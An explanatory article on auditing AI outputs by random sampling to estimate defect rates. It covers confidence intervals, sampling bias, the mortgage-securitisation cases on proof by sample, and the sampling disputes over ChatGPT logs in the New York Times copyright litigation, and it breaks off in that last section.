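# Statistical sampling of AI outputs to establish defect rates

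## Why AI outputs are audited by sample, and what a sample can show

Statistical sampling of AI outputs estimates how often an AI system's work is harmful or wrong without requiring anyone to read all of it. An output may be a chatbot's reply, a summary of a medical record or a piece of code. The population is the full set of outputs the estimate covers, and it must be clearly defined, such as all the replies a service gave in one month. An auditor draws a limited number of outputs from the population at random and checks each one against a standard written beforehand. An output that fails the standard is a defect. The auditor uses the share of defects in the sample to estimate the defect rate, which is the share of defects in the population.

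AI outputs have to be audited by sample because there are too many for people to review them all. Friar (2026) reported in *The Work Now Within Reach* that OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT, had more than one billion weekly active users across its products in September 2026. Users were already sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University digest of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. If a reviewer took three minutes over each reply, one day of that traffic would take 125 million hours to review, a full working day for more than 15 million people. Software can scan all of it, but people still have to check a sample to establish how often the software is wrong.

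### Twelve defects in four hundred outputs

Suppose an auditor wants the defect rate of ten billion outputs, about four days of ChatGPT's traffic at the 2025 pace, and draws 400 of them at random. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American judges, describes random selection as a lottery that gives every unit in the sampling frame a known, nonzero probability of being chosen. The frame is the list of records from which the auditor draws, and in the simplest design every record on it has the same chance. Taking the 400 most recent outputs, or 400 that look typical, is not random sampling. With a lottery, the auditor can use probability theory to estimate how far the sample's defect rate is likely to be from the true rate.

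The reviewers find 12 defects, so the estimate is 3%. Another draw of 400 from the same population might easily have contained 8 defects, or 17. Auditors usually express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. The version that statisticians call exact covers the range of true rates at which 12 defects would not be surprising. If the true rate were 1.6%, the auditor would expect about 6 defects in 400 and would find 12 or more in only about one draw out of 40. If it were 5.2%, the auditor would expect about 21, and 12 or fewer would be just as rare. The auditor therefore reports an estimate of 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 5.2%.

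A 95% confidence level means that if an auditor repeated the audit many times, drawing a new sample each time, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true defect rate. The calculation cannot show whether any particular interval is one of them.

The absolute margin of error is half the width of the interval, here about 1.8 percentage points. The relative margin is that figure divided by the rate, so 1.8 over 3, or 60%. When defects are rare, the absolute margin can make an estimate look more precise than it is. If half of the 400 outputs had been defective, the absolute margin would have been about 5 points, nearly three times as wide, but the relative margin would have been only 10%. The relative margin usually matters more for AI systems, because people tend to want an estimate of the total number of defects. They get one by extrapolation, which means applying the sample's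 rate to the whole population. For ten billion outputs, a 3% rate gives an estimate of 300 million defective outputs, with an interval from about 160 million to 520 million.

The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes roughly four times as many outputs. Finding 48 defects in 1,600 outputs gives the same 3% rate, with an interval of about 2.2% to 4.0%. At three minutes an output, the reading time rises from 20 hours to 80.

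The ten billion has so far played no part in the interval, which strikes many people as wrong. Surely a bigger population needs a bigger sample? A common approximation for the margin (it comes out slightly narrower than the exact method) shows how little the population's size matters:

$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;\times\;\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

Here *p* is the defect rate, *n* the sample size and *N* the population size. Only the second square root involves *N*. For 400 outputs drawn from a population of 10,000, it equals 0.98 and the margin is 1.64 points. For 400 drawn from ten billion, it is almost exactly 1 and the margin is 1.67 points. Each output drawn at random has a 3% chance of being defective, whatever the population's size. The margin is slightly smaller for the population of 10,000 only because the sample covers 4% of it, leaving 96% unexamined.

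### Sampling error and bias

Everything above concerns sampling error, the difference between sample and population that arises by chance. Bias is a difference caused by a flaw in how outputs are selected or checked, and it shifts the result in the same direction every time. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not bias.

Suppose an auditor's list omits a tenth of an AI system's outputs, perhaps because users deleted those conversations, and that 12% of the missing outputs are defective, against 2% of the rest. The true defect rate is then 3%. A random sample of 400 from the list will typically contain about 8 defects, which gives an estimate of 2% with an interval of about 0.9% to 3.9%. The estimate is too low, but the interval includes the true rate. If the auditor reviews 40,000 outputs instead, the estimate is still about 2%, but the interval narrows to between 1.9% and 2.1% and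 no longer includes the true rate.

The classic case of a biased sample is the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 American presidential election. The magazine received replies from 2.4 million people and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 57% to 43%. Roosevelt won by 62% to 38%. Kaye and Stern explain that the magazine took names from sources such as telephone books and club rosters when one household in four had a telephone, so its list over-represented affluent people. Only 24% of the 10 million people who received the questionnaire returned it, and they probably had stronger views than those who did not.

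*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) shows that a large biased sample can be less accurate than a much smaller one recruited more carefully. It compares three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with the official count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a wave was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses a wave and much more careful recruitment, was off by 4.2 points at that stage, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

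Their analysis rests on an identity that splits the error of any sample average into three factors:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

The last factor, *σ*, is the standard deviation, which measures how much the population varies. The middle factor grows as the sample becomes a smaller fraction of the population. The first, *ρ*, is the correlation between being in the sample and being defective. In a random draw, *ρ* differs from zero only by chance, and its typical size is about one over the square root of *N*. This cancels the *N* in the middle factor, which is why the population size dropped out of the earlier calculation. The cancellation fails if selection is related to defectiveness.

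In the example of the deleted conversations, with 40,000 outputs drawn from ten billion, a correlation of only about −0.0001 between being defective and being sampled accounts for the whole one-point error. By the measure that Bradley and colleagues used, the estimate from those 40,000 reviews is about as accurate as one from 290 reviews in a proper random draw. They could calculate the bias in the vaccine surveys only because an independent count existed. Nobody has such a count of defective AI outputs, since it would make an audit unnecessary. An auditor therefore has to keep bias out at the start and cannot expect to measure it afterwards.

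Whether a sample is biased also depends on the question it is used to answer. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) charts how people's use of the chatbot grows after they sign up, using a 0.1% sample of newer users, which is plenty on a service of that size. The sample excludes banned users, users under 18 and anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days, which seems reasonable for a study of adoption. It would be a poor basis for a rate of harmful outputs, because it leaves out children and the people OpenAI banned. OpenAI gives a similar caution about its *Signals individual data* (2026), a regular publication based on a sample of messages. The data cover only individual plans, excluding enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex, so they probably underrepresent business and technical use. A rate of faulty code computed from those messages would not apply to Codex.

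Bias can also enter after the sample is drawn. If reviewers miss a third of the defects, they will estimate a true defect rate of 3% as 2%, and reviewing more outputs won't correct the error.

### Loan files and bullets

Lawyers and factory inspectors faced the same problem of volume long before chatbots existed. For lawyers, it arose with mortgages. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled home loans by the thousand and sold investors certificates backed by the borrowers' repayments, a practice known as securitisation. Buyers relied on the seller's statements about the loans, typically that the lenders had followed their underwriting standards (the rules on who may borrow, and how much), that appraisers had valued the homes properly, and that the loans did not exceed certain proportions of the homes' value. A statement that the seller guarantees in the contract is a warranty,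 and many contracts obliged the seller to buy back a loan that breached one. After the crisis, investors alleged that the loans had been far riskier than the sellers claimed. Proving this for any one loan meant re-underwriting it, which is checking its original file again against the rules that the seller said it met.

In *Massachusetts Mutual Life Insurance Company v. Residential Funding Company*, the federal judge Patti Saris (2013) described a suit by the insurer MassMutual over untrue statements in the sale of certificates, for which it had paid about $2 billion. The certificates were backed by 99 pools containing 278,609 loans. Re-underwriting a loan file took two to three hours and cost hundreds of dollars. Even at $200 a file, re-underwriting every loan would have cost more than $55 million and taken well over half a million hours. MassMutual instead proposed to sample 100 loans from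 each pool, 9,900 in all. It needed a separate sample for each pool because it was making a claim about each one.

Its statistician, Charles Cowan, calculated that 96 loans would give a margin of at most 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, and rounded up. A margin of 5 points would have required 400 loans per pool. Ten points either way is tolerable if about half the loans are bad. In the illustration Saris used, a finding of 50% becomes a range of 40% to 60%. That margin would be of little use for an AI service with a defect rate of 3%. Three defects in 100 outputs give an exact interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. Drawing a sample, re-underwriting it and extrapolating became a hallmark of large mortgage cases. By the time Law360 published *The Rise and Fall of Statistical Sampling in RMBS Cases* (2018), however, courts were growing sceptical of the procedure where contracts called for proof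 loan by loan.

The factory practice is acceptance sampling. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook from the American standards agency NIST, describes its early use by the US military to test bullets during the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing every one would have left none to ship, while testing none risked failures in battle. Harold Dodge, who popularised the method with Harry Romig, reasoned that an inspector should pick a random sample from each lot, or batch, and accept or reject the whole lot based on the sample. The same approach suits goods that survive testing but are slow or expensive to check, as AI outputs are. NIST stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its quality. For example, an inspector who finds twelve defects in a sample of 400 accepts the lot if the plan allows fifteen and rejects it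 if the plan allows only ten. The inspector doesn't need to know whether the true defect rate is nearer 2% or 5% to make either decision.

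## Deciding what the sample has to prove

Twelve defects in 400 outputs are good evidence that about 3% of the ten billion outputs were defective. People usually want to learn more than that from the sample. A user wants to know whether the reply she received was defective, and the company wants to know how often next month's replies will be defective. Before drawing the sample, an auditor has to decide which of these questions it must answer, because they require different evidence.

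A rate claim is about the share of outputs that are defective in a closed population, one that is already complete, such as October's outputs. An item claim is about one particular output. A forecast is about outputs the system has not yet produced.

A random sample directly supports a rate claim, but it settles an item claim only for the outputs that someone reviewed. For any other output, the auditor can say only that it has a 3% chance of being defective. In the example, reviewers have identified 12 defective outputs out of roughly 300 million, and the calculation doesn't help find the rest. Reviewing 40,000 outputs instead of 400 would identify about 1,200 defective ones.

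### Why a rate is not a forecast

Forecasts fail for a different reason, which the American statistician W. Edwards Deming explained in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975). He distinguished enumerative studies from analytic ones. An enumerative study guides action on the material in the frame, as when a buyer assays samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. An analytic study guides action on the process that produced the material, in order to get better product later. Deming's test for telling them apart is to imagine examining every unit. This would answer the enumerative question, within the limits of the inspection method, but even a complete count of last week's product would be inconclusive for the analytic question.

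A company that reviewed every output from October would know October's defect rate, apart from reviewers' mistakes, but could not use that review to calculate a margin of error for November. Any result depends on the conditions of the test, and Deming pointed out that those exact conditions will never recur. He wrote that no statistical method can extrapolate from a drug trial to longer use of the drug or to other patients. He scorned an airline's promise to him that its new aircraft would have 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, because past tests could not cover every condition the aircraft would meet.

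Past rates can still be useful. Deming described a railway that had studied its loads of iron ore pellets for two years and found little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight per car. The engineers and accountants used the result for planning because they were confident that the next year would be much the same. Statistical theory could not have given them that confidence, which came from knowing the railway.

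An AI system's defect rate can change even if the model stays the same, because the mix of requests can change. Suppose a fifth of October's requests are for code, and 10% of the answers to those are defective, compared with 1.25% of all other answers. The overall rate is 3%. If code grows to two fifths of requests in November, the overall rate rises to 4.75%. A sample of 1,600 outputs could correctly put October's rate between 2.2% and 4.0%, but it would be a mistake to use that interval as a forecast for November.

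Before release, developers commonly score a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things the score might mean: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on those particular questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for the chance that a different selection of questions would have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

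The usual method divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, intervals based on this result are valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Evaluators who don't specify which accuracy they are estimating can't tell whether the interval is right. Even generalized accuracy is not a reliable forecast of what users will see, because their requests don't come from the same population as benchmark questions. In March 2026, some of the same researchers published a second NIST report on the growing need to monitor AI systems in use.

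### What American law generally allows

The mortgage litigation is useful for comparing rate claims with item claims because it involved no forecasts. The lenders had already made all the loans, and the pools were closed.

American law has no general rule against proof by sample. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at a pork plant in Iowa claimed pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had kept no records of that time, so an expert timed a sample of workers on video and took averages. The US Supreme Court let the whole group rely on the averages, because each worker could have used the same evidence when suing alone. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Court had refused to let about 1.5 million women pursue a joint claim of sex discrimination. It also rejected a plan to try a sample of their claims and apply the success rate and average award to everyone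 else, because Wal-Mart was entitled to contest each woman's right to back pay.

The Tyson workers did similar jobs in one plant under one policy, while Wal-Mart's local managers made separate pay decisions in thousands of stores. An average can represent an individual when the individuals are much alike. It works badly for defects, because each output is either defective or not, and a 3% defect rate describes only the group.

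Lawyers in the mortgage cases often agreed on the arithmetic. *In Re: RFC and ResCap Liquidating Trust Litigation* (Nelson, 2015) concerned 23 suits by a company that had bought loans from many lenders and packaged them for investors. The company's expert proposed sampling 150 loans per lender, enough for a margin of error of at most 8 percentage points at 95% confidence. The lenders' counsel told the judge that they did not dispute this calculation, but they did dispute whether a breach rate, however accurate, could prove anything relevant under the contracts. The judge left that question for later.

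### Where courts accepted a rate

Most of the early successes went to bond insurers, which had promised to cover any payments investors didn't receive. One of them, MBIA, sued the lender Countrywide for fraud and breach of contract after paying out billions of dollars. American Banker's *Plaintiffs in Private-Label MBS Cases Have New Weapon* reported that MBIA wanted to examine 400 loan files from each of 15 securitisations, 6,000 in total, instead of all 368,000. In December 2010 the New York trial judge Eileen Bransten agreed, reasoning that sampling is a widely used way to present evidence about a large population. MBIA still had to prove every element of its claims, and she postponed ruling on objections to its methods. Bank of America, which by then owned Countrywide, continued to argue that the contracts required proof loan by loan.

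The contract in Rakoff (2013), *Assured Guaranty Municipal Corp. v. Flagstar Bank, FSB*, was less favourable to the insurer. Assured had insured two securitisations of home equity loans, one with about 10,000 loans and the other with just over 5,000. Its "sole remedy" for a loan that breached a warranty was to have Flagstar take the loan back or replace it. Assured still used a sample to prove both that Flagstar was liable and how much it owed. Flagstar objected that judging a breach required considering the entire loan file. Rakoff answered that sampling was an accepted method of proof in such cases and that the sample reflected the proportions in the whole pool.

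He also rejected the objection that Assured had not given notice of each bad loan. In his view, Assured's letter alleging pervasive breaches triggered Flagstar's duty to repurchase every materially defective loan in the pools. Law360 recounts that the period for fixing defects had passed, and that a defaulted loan was worth nothing to Flagstar anyway. Assured sought money to cover about $90 million in insurance claims it had paid, and it won.

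Some insurers had bargained for wider rights. In *Syncora v. EMC* (2011), a federal judge held that one of them could use a sample to seek a remedy for the whole pool, according to Orrick's *S.D.N.Y. Holds Monoline Insurer Can Pursue Pool-Wide Remedy*.

Investors who sued over false statements were in a similar position. MassMutual claimed that the sellers had misdescribed the pools behind its certificates, and it offered its 9,900 sampled files to show the rate of misrepresentation in each pool. It did not ask anyone to buy back a particular loan, and the judge refused to exclude its statistician. Another judge rejected a challenge to sampling in a suit by the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Law360's article, written by lawyers who represented lenders in the ResCap litigation, distinguishes most of the early rulings because they concerned insurers and fraud, where the plaintiff had to show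 deception across the pool rather than a breach in each loan.

New York's intermediate appeals court for Manhattan, the First Department, then went further in September 2019. It upheld Bransten (2018), the ruling in *Ambac Assur. Corp. v Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* that let another insurer rely on a sample although its contracts contained a repurchase protocol, a set procedure for buying back bad loans. The case involved 17 securitisations and more than 375,000 loans. Ambac's experts believed that almost 80% of the loans materially breached the warranties, but Countrywide had agreed to repurchase barely 5% of those that Ambac sent back before suing. Commercial Division Blog's *First Department Approves Sampling in RMBS Actions* (2019), on residential mortgage-backed securities, quotes the court's decision that insurers like Ambac could use samples to prove liability and damages "despite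 the language of the repurchase protocol". Commercial Division Blog's *First Department Endorses Sampling in RMBS Put-Back Litigation* (2020) records that the court used the same words in January 2020.

On the same day in 2019, the court also upheld sampling in a suit by a trustee, the bank that acts for the investors in a securitisation. That ruling is weaker support for sampling than it looks, because the judges saw no reason to undo steps already taken in the case. The defendant, DLJ, had started and then dropped an appeal against a 2013 order allowing the sample, and the two sides had spent four years agreeing on the correct files and guidelines for the sampled loans.

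### "Such Mortgage Loan"

Keenan (2017) gave the fullest refusal in *Homeward Residential, Inc. v. Sand Canyon Corporation*. Homeward was enforcing a lender's warranties on behalf of a trust that had started with more than 7,500 loans worth about $1.5 billion. Its statistician, Charles Cowan, who had also designed MassMutual's sample, planned to draw 293 loans from those that Homeward had already complained about and 265 from the rest, and to estimate the breach rate within 5 percentage points. Under questioning, he accepted that his method could give only a probability and could not determine which of the unexamined loans were in breach.

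Keenan thought a probability couldn't show which loans the lender had to repurchase, though he found no fault with the statistics. If a breach harmed the value of a loan and could not be cured, the lender had to repurchase "such Mortgage Loan" at a price based on that loan's unpaid balance and interest, or substitute a loan with a similar balance, interest rate, remaining term and other features. Nobody can calculate that price or match a substitute without identifying the loan. A breach rate also doesn't prove two conditions of the lender's duty: that the lender had discovered the breach or received notice of it, and that the breach had materially reduced the loan's value.

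Homeward replied, reasonably, that another clause in the contract would have no purpose if everything had to be proved one loan at a time. That clause required the lender to repurchase all the loans if it breached its promises about itself and the documents. Keenan answered that the parties had agreed on different triggers for different promises. His reading seems right, and the clause arguably hurts Homeward's case, since it shows that the drafters knew how to write a remedy for the whole pool when they wanted one.

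Several judges who refused sampling also relied on a sentence from a federal appeals court. In *Retirement Board v. Bank of New York Mellon* (2014), investors had sued a trustee over many trusts, including some in which they had never invested. The court wrote that the trustee's misconduct "must be proved loan-by-loan and trust-by-trust". It was deciding whether these investors could represent investors in the other trusts, and held that they could not, because evidence about their own trusts would not show which other trusts had problems. In a footnote, the court accepted that lower courts had sometimes allowed samples within individual trusts, but noted that these investors had cited no case in which one sample drawn across hundreds of trusts had proved liability for each trust.

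That remark has a sound statistical basis. Even when a rate is all anyone needs, the population sampled has to match the population the claim is about. If a company supplies 200 hospitals with software that summarises medical records, a random sample of 400 summaries will contain about two from each hospital. The sample can establish the rate for the company as a whole, but it provides almost no information about any one hospital.

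In *Royal Park Investments SA/NV v. The Bank of New York Mellon*, Woods (2019) thought other judges had read far too much into the sentence about loan-by-loan proof. Royal Park, an investor in five trusts, accused the trustee of failing to enforce the lenders' duty to repurchase bad loans. It wanted to use samples to show what the trustee would have found had it investigated, and how much its inaction had cost investors. Woods reasoned that the appeals court had been discussing proof of misconduct, which is separate from the amount of damage. The sole-remedy clauses limited claims against the lenders, but Royal Park was suing the trustee for money. Under New York contract law, damages need only "a stable foundation for a reasonable estimate", and a breach rate might well provide one.

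Woods still refused the samples. They would have cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they mattered only if the trustee had a duty to investigate the loans. Royal Park had not yet produced convincing evidence of that duty, so he found the expense out of proportion to the needs of the case.

The strongest authority for proof by item is the 2022 decision in *U.S. Bank v. DLJ* by the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court. The trustee sought damages for 783 loans but had named only 303 of them in letters sent before the suit (New York Appellate Digest). In 2019 the First Department had allowed the other 480 to stay in the case, partly because the first letter had also warned about the pool as a whole. *Loans Not Identified in Timely RMBS Putback Notice Still Subject to Putback* (Commercial Division Blog, 2019) reported the court's reasoning that later notices naming more loans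 related back to that letter. SIFMA (2021), the securities industry's trade association, urged the Court of Appeals to reject this approach and argued that proof by sampling would undermine remedies written for individual loans.

The Court of Appeals reversed by six votes to one, according to Orrick's *Credit Suisse and DLJ Mortgage Capital Secure Major RMBS Litigation Win* (2022), the winning lawyers' own account. The majority read the contract as "clearly contemplating a loan-by-loan approach". Kramer Levin's *New York Court of Appeals Tightens Notice Requirements in RMBS Litigation* explains that the trustee could recover only for loans it had named before suing or that DLJ had independently found to be in breach. The holding concerned notice, so it doesn't forbid a trustee from sampling among loans it has properly named. But a trustee that has examined each loan closely enough to name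 it has little need for a sample. Lower courts have applied the rule strictly. In December 2023 a trial judge dismissed the repurchase claims in a separate suit by U.S. Bank against DLJ because the trustee had not given timely notice, as Eilender, Kissane and colleagues (2024) reported in *RMBS Trustee's Failure to Provide Timely Notice of Breach of Representations*.

### How far the remedy explains the rulings

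In most of the cases, the type of proof needed depends on what the plaintiff asks for, which may differ from the remedy in the contract. A demand that the lender take back a particular loan calls for proof by item, while a claim for an overall loss can be proved by rate. Assured and Ambac both had contracts with repurchase clauses, but they wanted reimbursement for insurance claims they had paid. Homeward was enforcing the buy-back itself. The distinction is less clear when foreclosure has wiped out a loan, because the lender can't take it back. A New York appeals court held in 2015 that investors may then seek money, and Woods noted that this significantly weakens the case against sampling for such loans.

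Royal Park fits this pattern less well. It claimed an overall loss, but the court still refused to let it use sampling, because the defect rate would have helped only if Royal Park could first establish a duty. The First Department's ruling for Ambac is also hard to reconcile with how the Court of Appeals read a similar protocol in 2022.

The two sorts of claim should be kept apart because applying a pool's breach rate to each loan can make the seller buy back too many loans or too few. Civil courts generally ask whether a fact is more likely than not. Suppose a court judges every unread loan by the breach rate alone. If the rate is exactly 80%, each loan is more likely than not to be in breach, so the seller must buy back all of them, including the fifth that are sound. If the rate is 40%, each loan is probably sound and the seller buys back none. Damages based on the estimated total avoid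 both problems, because the seller pays for about 80% of the pool in the first case and 40% in the second.

The best argument against requiring proof item by item is that it makes large wrongs impossible to prove. David Grais, a lawyer for investors, told American Banker that sampling matters little to someone trying to return 100 loans but a great deal to someone trying to return 100,000. If he is right, a lender gains protection by breaking its promises more often. The expense did not persuade Keenan. Homeward had conceded that checking every loan was not literally impossible, and at $200 a file, the low figure from MassMutual's case, it would have cost about $1.5 million against alleged losses in the hundreds of millions. But the court would also have to consider the results, and if a judge spent ten minutes on each of 7,500 disputed loans, the trial would last more than 150 full days.

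The bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers shows how a full review can fail when a court requires one instead of a sample. Trustees for about 400 trusts claimed some $37 billion over roughly 1.8 million loans, although they had identified specific breaches in only about 4,700. In 2014 they asked to prove a large part of the claim with a random sample of 5,000 loans. Judge Shelley Chapman found their method deeply flawed and ordered a loan-by-loan review. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order Estimating Allowed Claim Pursuant to RMBS Settlement Agreement* (2018), the trustees' reviewers went through about 171,000 files and alleged breaches in about 94,000. Lehman's side then reviewed the allegations, but the number in dispute barely fell. After more than two years the parties were halfway through a five-step procedure that, in Chapman's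 words, "had failed to achieve its objective".

After a 22-day trial, Chapman estimated a single total of $2.38 billion, the amount Lehman had proposed under a settlement. She had no sample in evidence and little proof about most individual loans.

Lehman only partly supports the argument about unprovable wrongs. File-by-file proof did become unmanageable, but it isn't clear that a sample would have rescued the trustees' case. A properly drawn sample of 5,000 files would have estimated the share with alleged breaches, about 55%, to within 1.4 percentage points. But the parties mainly disagreed about which alleged breaches were genuine, and they would have had the same dispute over the sampled files, though a much shorter one.

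### Fines, refunds and releases

A regulator that wants to fine an AI company for the harm its system did in October needs to know the rate of defective outputs. October's outputs are a closed population, and the regulator can judge how serious the problem was without finding every defective one. Whether a sample is enough to set the fine depends on the law. Suppose a sample of 400 outputs contains 12 defective ones. That sample can support a fine based on the share or estimated number of defective outputs in the month. But if the law sets a fine per violation and requires the regulator to identify each one, the sample supports a fine for only the 12 it contains.

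A decision to release a model also depends on a defect rate, but users haven't generated the relevant outputs yet. The company can sample the model's test outputs and calculate a margin of error for those test conditions. Applying that result to real users relies on the company's judgement that they will make similar requests in similar proportions, and it should say so. It can check that judgement with a fresh sample once the model is in use.

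Compensation for one person is an item claim. Someone who relied on a faulty summary of her medical record needs that summary as evidence. At a defect rate of 3%, any given output is 97% likely to be sound, so a user who had only the rate would always lose, even with 300 million defective outputs in the population. A company also can't defeat her claim by showing that its defect rate is tiny, because someone has to read her output to determine whether it is defective.

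Reading every item makes much less sense when each is worth very little. The loans in Homeward's trust averaged about $200,000, so a $200 review cost a thousandth of the amount at stake. If a defective chatbot reply entitled its recipient to a ten-cent refund, three minutes of a reviewer's time would cost far more than the refund. The argument about unprovable wrongs is considerably stronger here than it was for mortgages. A sample could at least establish the total owed. For 300 million defective outputs, the total would be $30 million, with an interval from about $16 million to $52 million, and the company could pay that into a fund or credit it across all its users. Some people with sound replies would then receive money and those with defective ones would be underpaid, which is tolerable when the refund is ten cents but wouldn't be if the defect were a missed diagnosis.

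Businesses that buy AI services can settle much of this in the contract. One clause might give the customer a credit whenever the month's defect rate, estimated from a random sample drawn and judged by an agreed method, is above 2%. Another might promise a refund for each defective output that the customer reports within 30 days. A customer with only the second clause is in much the same position as the trustee in *U.S. Bank v. DLJ*. It should expect refunds only for the outputs it has reported individually, however good its sample is.

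## Securing the records and the draw against selection

A contract can require a random sample and still leave the supplier in charge of the records. The supplier can then lower the measured defect rate by choosing which outputs people review, or by deleting or replacing bad ones. A claimant who can use the same system can raise the measured rate by showing only the attempts that produced a defect. The confidence interval will look normal in both cases, because the formula assumes that the sample was drawn at random.

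### The riskiest 40%

The bank Nomura bought mortgages and packaged them into certificates, which it sold to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Before buying, it had reviewed about 40% of the loans, picking the ones that looked riskiest. When the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, sued over false statements about the loans, Nomura offered this review as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. In December 2014 the federal judge Denise Cote rejected that defence before trial, in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America*. Because the selection wasn't random, the results were weak evidence about the loans nobody had reviewed. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2017.

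Checking the riskiest loans and removing the bad ones makes the rest safer only if the risk ranking is reliable. But a buyer has to rank loans using the lender's own data, such as the borrower's income and the home's value, and those are the figures a dishonest lender misstates. A loan with an invented income looks safe and escapes review.

Suppose a bank reviews the 400 riskiest loans in a pool of 1,000 and rejects 100 of them. Targeting the riskiest loans is a sensible way to find bad ones, but it doesn't measure how many of the 600 unread loans are also bad. The number might be 20 or 200. If the 400 had been a random sample, the bank could have estimated from the same 100 rejections that about 150 of the unread loans were bad.

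Some bad loans stayed in the pools even after reviewers found them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, published figures from Clayton Holdings, a company that reviewed loans for many banks. Clayton checked 911,039 loans between January 2006 and June 2007, and 28% failed. The banks bought 39% of the failures anyway, or about 100,000 loans, which was 11% of all those reviewed. They typically had only part of a pool reviewed and bought most of the rest without review.

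An auditor of AI outputs needs both the reviewers' original verdicts and the list left after managers have overruled some of them. Correcting the defects that reviewers find leaves any defects in the outputs they didn't read uncorrected.

### Who deletes their chats

The copyright litigation against OpenAI has produced the most detailed public dispute over a sample of AI outputs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. By April 2025, a dozen similar cases had come together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence. The news publishers claim that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces some of them for users, which lawyers call regurgitation. Only OpenAI's logs can show how often users received such text.

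Those logs were never complete, because users can delete a conversation or hold it in a "Temporary Chat", and OpenAI erases both after about 30 days. At a hearing in January 2025, Wang described a hypothetical user who finds a way to get Times articles past the paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. She asked, "I mean, isn't that directly the problem?" On May 13 she ordered OpenAI to start keeping all the output logs it would otherwise delete.

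OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it was keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the relatively few it had destroyed could not make much difference. Her *Order* of May 2025 pointed out that this argument assumed the deleted conversations did not differ materially from the retained ones. She was right to question that assumption because, as the *Literary Digest* found, a huge pool does not prevent bias if people drop out for reasons related to what is being counted.

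OpenAI (2025) replied in a brief that the theory was speculative. It argued that ChatGPT was not designed to get round paywalls, and that nothing suggested people who used it that way were more likely to delete their chats. By the publishers' own estimate, only 0.006% of the data might be relevant. OpenAI also had a serious privacy objection, since people use ChatGPT to draft wedding vows and household budgets, and the order overrode their decision to delete those chats.

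The company suggested testing the assumption. Under OpenAI's *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025), submitted in June, it would draw two random samples of 5 million records each from American users' conversations between April 14 and May 14, 2025. The "test" sample would come from all conversations, and the "control" sample would leave out temporary and deleted ones. OpenAI would search the prompts in both for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", then give the publishers the number of hits. If the publishers found no material difference, the preservation order would end.

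Comparing the two pools was a good idea, but this design would have made a difference hard to see because the test sample mixed deleted conversations with retained ones. Suppose a tenth of conversations are deleted, and the hit rate is 0.006% among retained conversations and 0.012% among deleted ones. The control sample would contain about 300 hits and the test sample about 330, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. If OpenAI had drawn 5 million records from only the deleted conversations, they would have contained about 600 hits, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference from 300.

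The search terms were also a weak proxy. They would miss a user who pasted in the opening of an article and asked for the rest without naming the newspaper. The data covered only one month in 2025, more than a year after some users cleared their histories in response to the Times's lawsuit, and no sample could recover those deleted conversations.

In August 2025 Wang signed an agreed order for OpenAI to sample certain chats marked for deletion, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025). The parties would then privately discuss what the results meant for the preservation order. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended, as of September 26, OpenAI's duty to preserve new deletions. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. MLex's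 *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

The results are secret. The publishers described the exercise in a later filing, but the passage after "That spoliation exercise showed" was blacked out. The settlement doesn't show what the results were either, because the parties could have had many reasons to settle.

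### From 120 million logs to 20 million

The publishers also needed a sample of older conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts their first demand, in May 2025, at 1.4 billion conversations. By mid-2025 they were asking for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, OpenAI offered 20 million instead, arguing that a smaller sample would be easier to strip of personal details and still useful for statistics. The publishers went ahead with the 20 million.

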